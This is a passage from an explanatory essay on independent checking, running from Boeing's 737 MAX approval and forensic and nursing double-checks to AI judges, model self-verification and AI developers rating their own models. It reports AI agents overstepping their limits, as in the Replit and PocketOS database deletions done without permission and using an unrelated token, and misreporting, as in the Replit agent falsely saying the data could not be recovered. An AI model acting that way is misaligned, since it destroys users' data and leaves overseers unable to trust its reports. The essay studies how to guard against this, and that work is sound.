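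JATR believes that more FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design. That is plausible, but FAA engineers might also have approved the same design, because the assumption about pilots came from the FAA's own guidance and Boeing's analysis complied with it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said after the crashes that the crews had not reacted as both Boeing and the FAA had assumed. More FAA staff would have helped only if some of them had questioned the guidance or asked what would happen when one sensor failed.

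### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems, software and hardware, distinguishes three ways a checker can be independent of a developer. *Technical* independence means the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools where possible. *Managerial* independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report what it finds without the developer's permission. *Financial* independence means the developer doesn't control the budget for the check, and so can't weaken the check by cutting its funding.

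NASA applies all three in its programme in Fairmont, West Virginia, set up in the years after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers there analyse the software for important missions separately from the teams that write it. They report through NASA's safety organisation, and NASA funds them centrally. A project manager who is late or over budget therefore can't save time or money by cancelling their work.

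The accounts by JATR and the House committee suggest that the approval of the MAX fell short in all three respects:

| Independence | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | FAA office overseeing Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Relied on Boeing's analysis and the FAA's guidance about pilots | Relied on Boeing's documents and the same guidance |
| Managerial | Had to try to resolve problems inside Boeing first | Was a separate agency, but learned too little and too late |
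| Financial | Drew their pay from Boeing | Had public funding, but too few experienced engineers |

Boeing's own safety work wasn't technically independent either. Each team assessed the safety of the system it had designed, and JATR could not establish whether Boeing had an independent safety group to coordinate these assessments. JATR also got the impression that the teams used hazard assessments to document a finished design, when they should have used them to find hazards the design had to prevent.

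But some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA did notice the problem, so a lack of technical independence doesn't explain everything. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the plane, one raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, dismissed the concerns, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. The reviewers had the skill to question the assumption, but they had no separate organisation to turn to when their colleagues disagreed.

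Boeing's procedures made that difficult. JATR reports that employees with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's delegated organisation first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand an approach the FAA had already documented, and then had to give their own organisation a summary. In Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of those who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt under pressure may have been more likely to respond, or less likely if they doubted their answers would stay anonymous, so the true share could be higher or lower. Because Boeing ran the survey, the committee's political make-up can't account for the result.

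At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, the speed trim system, because they feared that calling it new would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. According to the House committee, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to this plan.

The FAA was not fully independent of Boeing's interests either. A checker with its own offices and budget can still depend on good relations with the company it checks. The committee describes cases, including one about lightning protection on the 787, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety problems.

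The NTSB's seven recommendations of September 2019 deal mainly with the assumption that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider every assessment that relies on this assumption, accounting for all the alerts that might sound at once, and to require the same of other airliner manufacturers. It also called for tested methods of checking assumptions about how pilots react. The FAA and the industry had known for years that such methods were missing. A joint study in 2002 found that nobody could estimate how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

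JATR's members focused more on the reviewers. They wanted the FAA to have enough experienced engineers, and they wanted Boeing's delegated employees to be able to speak to those engineers without fear of punishment. They also wanted manufacturers to have a safety group separate from the design teams, with enough authority to change a design.

Both kinds of reform are necessary. A reviewer who is fully free to object will still approve the design if the guidance says that pilots react in time. A realistic simulator test will make no difference if the results stay with the people who need the design to pass. After the crashes, the FAA brought in an independent team of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned software (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The FAA's own review of the changes (2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack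 sensor as the first safety issue.

### Reviewers who know the first answer

A checker who works for a different organisation, with separate funding, can still lose much of their independence by seeing the proposer's answer before starting. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. A computer search listed people with similar prints, and an FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and the head of the unit agreed. The Spanish police compared the prints and told the FBI in April that the two did not match, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. Two weeks later, while he was still in custody, the Spanish police identified the print as that of an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The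 FBI then withdrew its identification and apologised.

The US Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in a 2006 report. The two men's prints were unusually similar, which made the first mistake easier. But once the examiners had found some matching features, they began to see others in the blurred Madrid print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's clear one. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. The second examiner knew the first had already made an identification, so he began with a conclusion to confirm.

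A court-appointed fingerprint expert who examined the evidence for Mayfield's defence also confirmed the match. He didn't work for the FBI and had no obvious reason to favour it, but he knew what it had concluded. The Spanish examiners reached their conclusion through their own comparison, but the FBI treated it as something to argue against and sent one of its examiners to Madrid to explain the match.

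The FBI laboratory later introduced *blind verification* for some cases. The second examiner receives the prints but not the first examiner's conclusion. However, if a laboratory asks for a second opinion only when the first examiner has found a match, the request itself reveals the conclusion. Some requests therefore need to involve prints that the first examiner thought did not match.

### Double-checks on a children's ward

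Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose of medicine before a patient receives it. At a children's hospital in Sydney, the rules required the second nurse to do this independently and barred the nurses from telling each other any details of the medicine before or during the check. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find the errors.

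The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1%) independently. For 3,296 (92.5%), a second nurse checked the dose after the first had told her something about it, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed double-check and 71 per 100 without one. The reviewer also counted departures from the manufacturer's instructions and the hospital's procedures as errors, which probably helps to explain the high rates. After adjustment for differences between the patients, nurses and wards, double-checking had no clear effect on the number of errors or their potential severity.

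The result shows that a hospital can have a detailed policy of independent checking, with more than nine in ten nurses apparently complying, and get almost no independent checks. Because the nurses hardly ever checked independently, it can't show whether independent checks work. It also doesn't prove that the checks they did do are useless. Only 231 doses were available for comparison, so the estimate is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, that took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

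Checks that nurses chose to make may have worked better. Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416 of them. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the difference remained after the statistical adjustment. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so here too the second nurse nearly always knew something about the first one's answer. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check. Perhaps they asked when they were unsure, and their colleagues looked harder because they knew this. But the optional checks weren't assigned at random, so the checked doses may have differed from the rest in some other way.

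In an earlier simulation, researchers did assign the checks at random and planted errors for the nurses to find. Seven of the 21 pairs who had to double-check found them, compared with two of the 22 in the single-check group. The second nurse seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the pairs in the double-check group still missed the errors.

A second nurse who hears the first nurse's answer can miss the mistake behind it. Suppose a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 12 kilograms, so the correct dose is 180 milligrams. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms, prepares 315 milligrams and asks a colleague, "Fifteen times 21 is 315, isn't it?" The colleague does the multiplication and agrees, without checking the weight. If the first nurse had handed her the chart and asked her to work out the dose, she would probably have written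 down 180 milligrams, and the nurses would have had to find out why their figures differed before giving the drug.

The second nurse has to record her own answer before she sees the first nurse's, because people can easily persuade themselves that they would have reached the same result. The nurses also need a rule for disagreements. If the senior nurse's answer simply wins, the other calculation is wasted, so they should both go back to the chart or ask the doctor. Even a fully blind check won't catch a wrong weight in the chart, because both nurses will calculate the same wrong dose from it. They can discover that mistake only by weighing the child.

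Checking a result without seeing the answer first takes longer than confirming it, and some answers don't need it. If a colleague claims to know the combination of a safe, the checker can safely hear it first, because expectations don't affect whether the safe opens. Knowing the answer does the most damage when the check depends on judgement, as with a blurred fingerprint, or when the checker can easily repeat one step and skip the others.

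### An AI agent's report on its own work

When an AI agent reports that it has finished a task, deleted only the files it was supposed to, or done something it can't undo, it is certifying its own work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, posted that Replit's programming agent had deleted a database without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said that the agent had hallucinated, or made up, this claim and that saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion.

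A false report that data are lost can do further harm, because the user may stop looking for a backup or overwrite the only recoverable copy while rebuilding the database. The claim is also easy to test without the agent. Someone can look for a checkpoint and try restoring it to a separate database. As with the safe, the result doesn't depend on what the agent said.

Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before it answers such questions. This should help, because the answer then rests on something other than the model's guess. But the documentation describes what the service can normally restore, not whether a usable checkpoint exists for a particular database.

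The agent also described the deletion as "a catastrophic error in judgment". People tend to believe admissions of guilt because the person making one usually has a reason not to. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which may write an apology only because one fits the conversation. The admission came from the same agent that wrongly described the data as lost, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong.

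When an agent reports that it has finished a task, the user can check the result. The user can rerun the tests that the agent says all pass, or compare file lists from before and after it reports deleting 40 temporary files. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical steps, such as deleting dormant accounts, to a fixed script that records who ran it, on what, when, and what changed. As long as the agent can't edit that record, it doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

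### When AI developers assess their own models

AI developers also certify their own work when they test their models and publish the results. Their argument for this resembles the one for delegation at Boeing. They have the unreleased models, the training records and the staff who understand them, and an outsider without these could miss problems that are obvious to insiders.

Sometimes the models themselves take part in the assessment. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its own models had made the ratings in its measure of how far AI has automated its research. This disclosure is useful, but it doesn't show whether the ratings are accurate. It is also unclear in which direction they might be wrong, since a developer may want a high figure to impress customers or a low one to reassure regulators.

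Researchers from outside the company could check the published figure blind, by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings. If the two sets of ratings differed mostly in one direction, the researchers could estimate how far the figure was off. They would need the original records of the work, because summaries written by the models would bring the models' judgement back into the comparison. They would also need to decide for themselves what counts as automated research, or they might repeat a mistake in the developer's definition.

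For any outside evaluator of an AI model, technical independence depends on whether the evaluator can design new tests and run them on the model, or can only read the developer's results. Managerial independence depends on who chooses what to test, and whether the evaluator can publish a bad result or take it to a regulator without the developer's consent. Financial independence depends on who pays and, because access can matter more to an evaluator than a fee, on whether the developer can withdraw access after an unwelcome finding.

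An evaluator who works in the developer's offices can see much more than one who receives a finished model, but also shares meetings, deadlines and perhaps friendships with the people whose work they review. That kind of access let some of Boeing's delegated employees spot the weakness in MCAS. An embedded evaluator therefore needs to be able to report directly to someone outside the company. That person needs enough staff and expertise to act on a warning, which the FAA office may not have had with 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliners.

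The evaluator also has to know which version of the model the approval covers. After the tests, a developer may keep training the model, give it new tools or remove a restriction. Boeing made a similar change when it gave MCAS more control over the stabiliser after analysing a weaker version. If the developer alone decides whether such a change is important enough to report, it is certifying its own work again. It is safer for the developer to report every change and for the evaluator to decide which ones need a new test.

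## Do language models catch their own errors, or each other's?

Outside evaluators can test a new version of a model, but they can't read every answer it gives afterwards. Developers often leave that work to language models. The checker may be the model that produced the answer, a different model (called a *judge*), or a panel of judges that votes. This is cheap and fast, but it helps only to the extent that the checker fails on different cases from the model that produced the answer.

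### Why models make the same mistakes

Rival companies train their models on much of the same public text, so if thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, all of their models may learn it. Many developers also train on text that other models wrote, which can pass on those models' mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work on a related problem, in which a judge shares sources of machine-written training data with the model it evaluates. Most developers also refine their models in similar ways, using examples of good answers and ratings of which answers people or other models prefer, so different models may come to judge the same kind of wrong answer correct.

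The proposer and the judge can also share an error because they read the same faulty source at the time of the check. If a shop's help page gives the wrong time limit for returns and both models read it, the judge will approve the wrong answer, even if the judge comes from another company and has nothing else in common with the proposer.

### An error in the model's own words

The simplest check is to have the model review its own answer. This can fail because the model lacks the knowledge to detect the mistake, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two causes by planting the same mistake in different places. In one version, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own answer begins with those words, and the model continues from there. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's mistake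 but not the one in its own answer.

Tsui ran this test on 14 open models, using 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions with an inserted error, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had really made. None of the 14 was a reasoning model. The result for each is a relative shortfall:

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of right final answers when the error is the model's}}{\text{share of right final answers when the error is the user's}}.$$

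The average shortfall was 64.5%. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of errors presented as its own has a shortfall of 65%. The 64.5% compares two success rates, and the models had not made these errors themselves, so Han is mistaken in citing it as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking.

Tsui also collected real errors that models had made in maths and factual answers and left uncorrected. When a model saw its own errors presented as someone else's, it caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so it knew enough to catch at least that share. It still missed most of them, which suggests that pasting an answer into a new message does little to fix self-checking.

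The shortfall on planted errors seems to come from training. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in datasets that developers use to refine models. The typical example had none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 in one dataset written by a reasoning model and 170 in another. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the shortfall by 89.3% on average, and training one small model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its shortfall by 76%.

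Reasoning models had little or no shortfall, so the 64.5% is a poor guide to them. Tsui also measured 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since superseded. "Wait" only prompts a model to use what it already knows, so it won't help if the model would misunderstand the question in the same way on a second reading.

### Lenient with everyone, or only with itself?

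A model that approves its own errors may approve nearly everything. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish general leniency from leniency towards a model's own answers. They gave six small open models questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model answered, then a fresh copy of the same model judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

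Jin and colleagues then had all six models judge every wrong answer from every model, without telling them which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments, and since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a mistake. They adjusted statistically for how lenient each checker was overall and how convincing each model's errors were to all the checkers. Any remaining difference was due to a model checking its own answers.

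Jin and colleagues express this difference as an *odds ratio*. The odds of acceptance are the chance that a checker accepts an answer divided by the chance that it rejects it, so a checker that accepts 60% of wrong answers has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds for the checker's own wrong answers divided by the odds for other models' wrong answers. A ratio of 1 means the checker accepts both at the same rate. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean for a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors.

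| Checker | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 60% of others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 78% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 89% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 93% |

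All six models were more lenient with themselves. One possible reason is that each model favours its own style, whether the answer is right or wrong. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own right answers, but they favoured their own wrong answers by 7.1 percentage points more on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12). The gap ranged from −7 points for one model to +26 for another. So favouring its own style seems to explain part of a model's leniency, and making the same mistakes when checking as when answering may explain some of the rest.

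Hiding the first answer did not help these models, though it would probably help a second nurse. Jin and colleagues had each model solve the question again without seeing its earlier answer. When the earlier answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time, and was right only about 8% of the time. A check that accepted an answer if the second attempt matched it let through between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% when the models could see the answer they were judging. Hiding the answer removes the pull of a suggestion, but the same model may still misread the same image in the same way, just as a nurse redoing her own calculation may still read 12 kilograms as 21.

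Jin and colleagues got better results by asking the model a narrower question. If the original answer puts a shadow in the left lung and a second attempt puts it in the right, they ask a fresh copy of the model which side the shadow is on, without showing it either answer. A separate step then selects the answer that this observation supports, with no indication of which answer came first. This lowered the acceptance of wrong answers to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative they tried.

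The new method also rejected more right answers, so balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%. A coin toss would score 50%. In a small experiment about the position of a marked box, the models gave a correct verdict only 57% of the time, even when Jin and colleagues told them the one coordinate that settled the question.

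The 71% probably doesn't apply to other subjects. In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower for everyday pictures than for medical ones. Larger models might also do better.

False approvals do more damage when a model revises its work based on its own checks. Jin and colleagues had each model answer, check itself and try again for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the model's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% for the first answers to 38.6% for the final ones.

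### How often do two models give the same wrong answer?

A model from another company should be a better checker if its errors are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public collection of test results and 71 on another. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that this rate was 60% on some benchmarks.

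To judge that number, we need to know how often two models would agree by chance. If both choose at random among the wrong options, they will agree a third of the time on a question with four options and a ninth of the time on one with ten. These rates are easy to exceed because people who write such questions choose wrong options that look tempting, so even two students who have never met would agree more often than chance.

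Some pairs of models chose the same wrong answer much more often than tempting options could plausibly explain. Two of Meta's Llama models did so on 97% of the questions both missed, which is unsurprising because Meta seems to have built one from the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A developer who paired them because they came from different companies would have got almost no independence. Both models are old now, but different company names still don't guarantee that models make different errors.

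Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models overlap more in their errors, particularly when both models in a pair are accurate. This is roughly what Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest, because accurate models get most easy questions right and so tend to fail on the same hard ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of similarity between models called CAPA and tested models as judges. They argued that the similarity between capable models makes them less useful as overseers of one another. If errors continue to overlap more as accuracy rises, newer models will make fewer errors, but a judge of similar ability will miss a larger share of them.

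*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most common wrong answer. The actual share varied by question, spread fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. On some questions, a panel of all 37 models would therefore have been unanimous and wrong, at least according to the answer key. A few of the key's answers may be mistaken, since an error there would also make every good model look wrong.

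Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family, a line of related models usually from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* tested panels that choose the better of two answers, with judges from four families, and found this preference in every family. Much of the preference was related to how much probability the judge assigned to the wording, so hiding which model wrote each answer would probably not remove it.

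### Nine judges with about two votes

Developers use panels of language models as judges in the hope that the models will make different mistakes and outvote each other's. If each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

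The judges evaluated 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. For these three datasets, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt.

To measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli calculated the correlation for every pair and converted the average, $\bar\phi$, into a number of effective votes:

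$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding similar judges can't raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many there are.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel, if the judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
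| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge makes its usual kinds of mistakes independently of the others. For the first three datasets, the simulation also accounts for item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item. Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the gap on MNLI. But items that people agree on may still be hard for language models. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, that alone would be enough to produce a large overlap between the judges.

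The comparison with the best single judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that judge after seeing the results. It is also debatable whether a judge is wrong when it disagrees with the majority on an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

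All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Disagreement on a panel can therefore help identify cases that need a closer look, even when agreement proves little.

Choosing judges from different families barely helped. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Removing Gemini made the panel 1.3 percentage points more accurate. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the overlap and reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

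Newer models have superseded most of Kohli's judges, but other measurements from 2026 show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models had 3.51 effective votes on the main dataset, and 3.36 and 2.89 on two others. These results are somewhat better than those of Kohli's panel, but still far below ten.

*SynthAVE* (2026) is more favourable to panels. Its 21 judge configurations, which checked labels for products in online shops, amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still outperformed every single judge in it. Model family mattered more than in Kohli's experiment, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some configurations differed in their prompts, and *SynthAVE* concludes that adding a new family helps much more than adding a new prompt.

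These results are compatible with Kohli's. A panel with only two or three effective votes can still beat a single judge if its members are about equally good. If one judge is much better than the rest, the others may outvote it when it is right. Either way, a much smaller panel would have given the developer most of the benefit. In Kohli's study, five judges provided 90% of the effective votes that nine did.

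A person added to the panel may still miss some of the errors the models miss. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI model's explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People spotted 69% of planted contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the explanation skipped a necessary step. Models given the same task were also worst at omissions. A person and a model who both check only what the text says can easily overlook the same missing step.

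### When a larger panel approves more wrong answers

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that roughly a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, got past at least six of eight judges. A majority vote makes matters worse in such cases, as with Eckhardt and Lee's voting programs, because a wrong answer that each judge accepts 70% of the time will almost always get past a large panel.

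The same vote also rescues right answers that one judge might have rejected, so the net effect depends on which gain is larger. Let $T_1$ be the share of right answers that a single judge accepts and $F_1$ the share of wrong ones. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares that a majority of $k$ judges accepts. Iyengar shows that when a system can draw as many candidate answers as it needs, going from one judge to $k$ makes the accepted answers less reliable exactly when

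$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

For example, suppose there are 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. A judge accepts each right answer 95% of the time. Of the wrong answers, a judge accepts each of the 400 convincing ones 70% of the time and always rejects the other 600.

| Judges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 950 | 280 | 22.8% |
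| Majority of three | 993 | 314 | 24.0% |
| Majority of five | 999 | 335 | 25.1% |
| A very large panel | 1,000 | 400 | 28.6% |

The real judges met Iyengar's condition on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. So larger panels are not always harmful, and a developer has to test the judges on labelled answers to find out whether a larger panel would do harm.

The effect of adding judges depends on the voting rule. If every judge must approve an answer, an extra judge can only add rejections, of right answers as well as wrong ones. With a majority vote, two extra judges can let a wrong answer through by outvoting one that correctly rejected it.

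Drawing more answers from a model runs into a similar problem. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solved about 27% of a set of 128 MATH problems on one attempt. Ten attempts solved 61% at least once, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard for it, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. A second model, Gemma-7B, tended to fail on the same ones, and the correlation between the two models' success rates across problems was 0.80. When a right answer does appear, the system still has to recognise it. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B found a right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

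### Better proposers make errors that are harder to catch

The overlap between two models has mattered most so far, but how capable each one is also matters. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same 15 models as proposers and checkers, so each model judged answers from all 15, including its own. The test covered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. The checker normally saw four right and four wrong answers from each proposer on each problem, so an unreliable proposer didn't give it more errors to find.

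As the proposers became stronger, the checkers accepted slightly more of their right answers but rejected far fewer of their wrong ones. This is probably because weak models make visible mistakes, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a conclusion that contradicts an earlier line. A strong model makes few of these, and when it is wrong, it has often misunderstood one condition and then reasoned correctly from there. A checker that misunderstands the same condition will miss the error. Similarly, the errors that survive a chain of gates are the ones the checker tends to miss.

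A better proposer can therefore bring less improvement than its own error rate suggests. If the old model is wrong 20% of the time and the checker misses a fifth of its errors, 4% of all proposals are wrong and get through. If a new model is wrong only 10% of the time but the checker misses two-fifths of its errors, the figure is still 4%. In a milder case, Zhou and colleagues found that using GPT-4o as the checker shrank the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B by 75.7%.

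Iyengar found the same trend on three sets of programming problems, but suggests that developers can partly correct it. When a checker scores each answer, the pass mark may be too low for a strong proposer, and the developer can raise it. Raising it helps only if the checker still scores right answers above wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models that are good at solving problems are generally better at checking solutions. This was clearest on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only beyond a certain level. When a strong model wrote the solutions, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was no more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. The models are mostly from 2024, so these comparisons are out of date.

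### A capable judge or an independent one?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes some work to discover that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, but anyone with a calculator can confirm it by multiplying. Zhou and colleagues call this *verification asymmetry*. Where it exists, a weak checker can be reliable, and it hardly matters whether the checker is related to the proposer, because the calculator that confirms the answer isn't. The medical images lacked this asymmetry, since the checker had to interpret the image to decide whether a shadow was in the left lung, and that was the task the first model had got wrong.

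A tool can create some of this advantage. A model that runs a program, looks up a record or calculates a sum gets a result that doesn't depend on its judgment of the answer. According to earlier research that Han cites, models rarely fix their reasoning by reflecting on it, and reliable improvement generally needs external feedback. But the tool has to test the point in doubt. When Jin and colleagues gave their models a true coordinate that had no bearing on the question, the share of correct verdicts didn't rise and may have fallen slightly.

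If no tool can settle the matter, the developer may have to choose between a strong judge related to the proposer and a weaker, unrelated one. The evidence on unrelated judges is mixed. Kohli found only a small benefit from mixing model families and *SynthAVE* found a larger one, while Zhou and colleagues cite a separate study in which checking by another family worked particularly well. Ability clearly helps, and Kohli's best judge matched or beat a diverse panel, or very nearly did, on all four datasets. None of these results directly compares a strong related judge with a weaker unrelated one on the same errors.

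The first section's formula for a checker's overall miss rate, $s + (1-s)m$, shows why neither choice is always right. Suppose the strong relative shares 30% of the proposer's errors ($s$) and misses 10% of the others ($m$), for an overall miss rate of 37%. If a weaker, mostly unrelated judge shares only 5% but misses half of the others, its overall miss rate is 52.5%. The relative is then the better checker, even though it shares more of the proposer's errors. The unrelated judge would be better if it missed less than about a third of the errors it doesn't share.

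The developer could require approval from both judges. If their misses were unrelated, 19% of the errors would get past the pair, about half as many as get past the stronger judge alone. Kohli's correlations suggest the real figure would be higher. The weak judge would also reject many correct answers, which may be acceptable before a deletion but not in a busy help desk.

A developer can make the choice without knowing $s$ and $m$ separately. The test is to run both judges on the proposer's past errors, mixed with some of its right answers, and count what each judge accepts and what both accept. A strong judge that shares too many errors with the proposer will do badly, and so will an independent judge that is too weak for the problem. The developer has to repeat the test after replacing the proposer, since the new model's mistakes will be different and probably harder to spot.

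## How is an independent check on a destructive action built?

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. No person or other AI reviewed the request first. Jer Crane, the founder, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

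The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the company's staging environment. When a login credential didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the cloud provider Railway. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete anything else. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds, without requiring confirmation.

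When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but this one fits what happened. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the rule's literal wording didn't cover a request to a cloud provider. PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but these too were only text, and the agent alone decided whether they applied.

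Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies, who were his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

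The data came back a few days later, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

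### Six things to separate

A checker can share the proposer's mistake in six ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| What they share | How an error gets through | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
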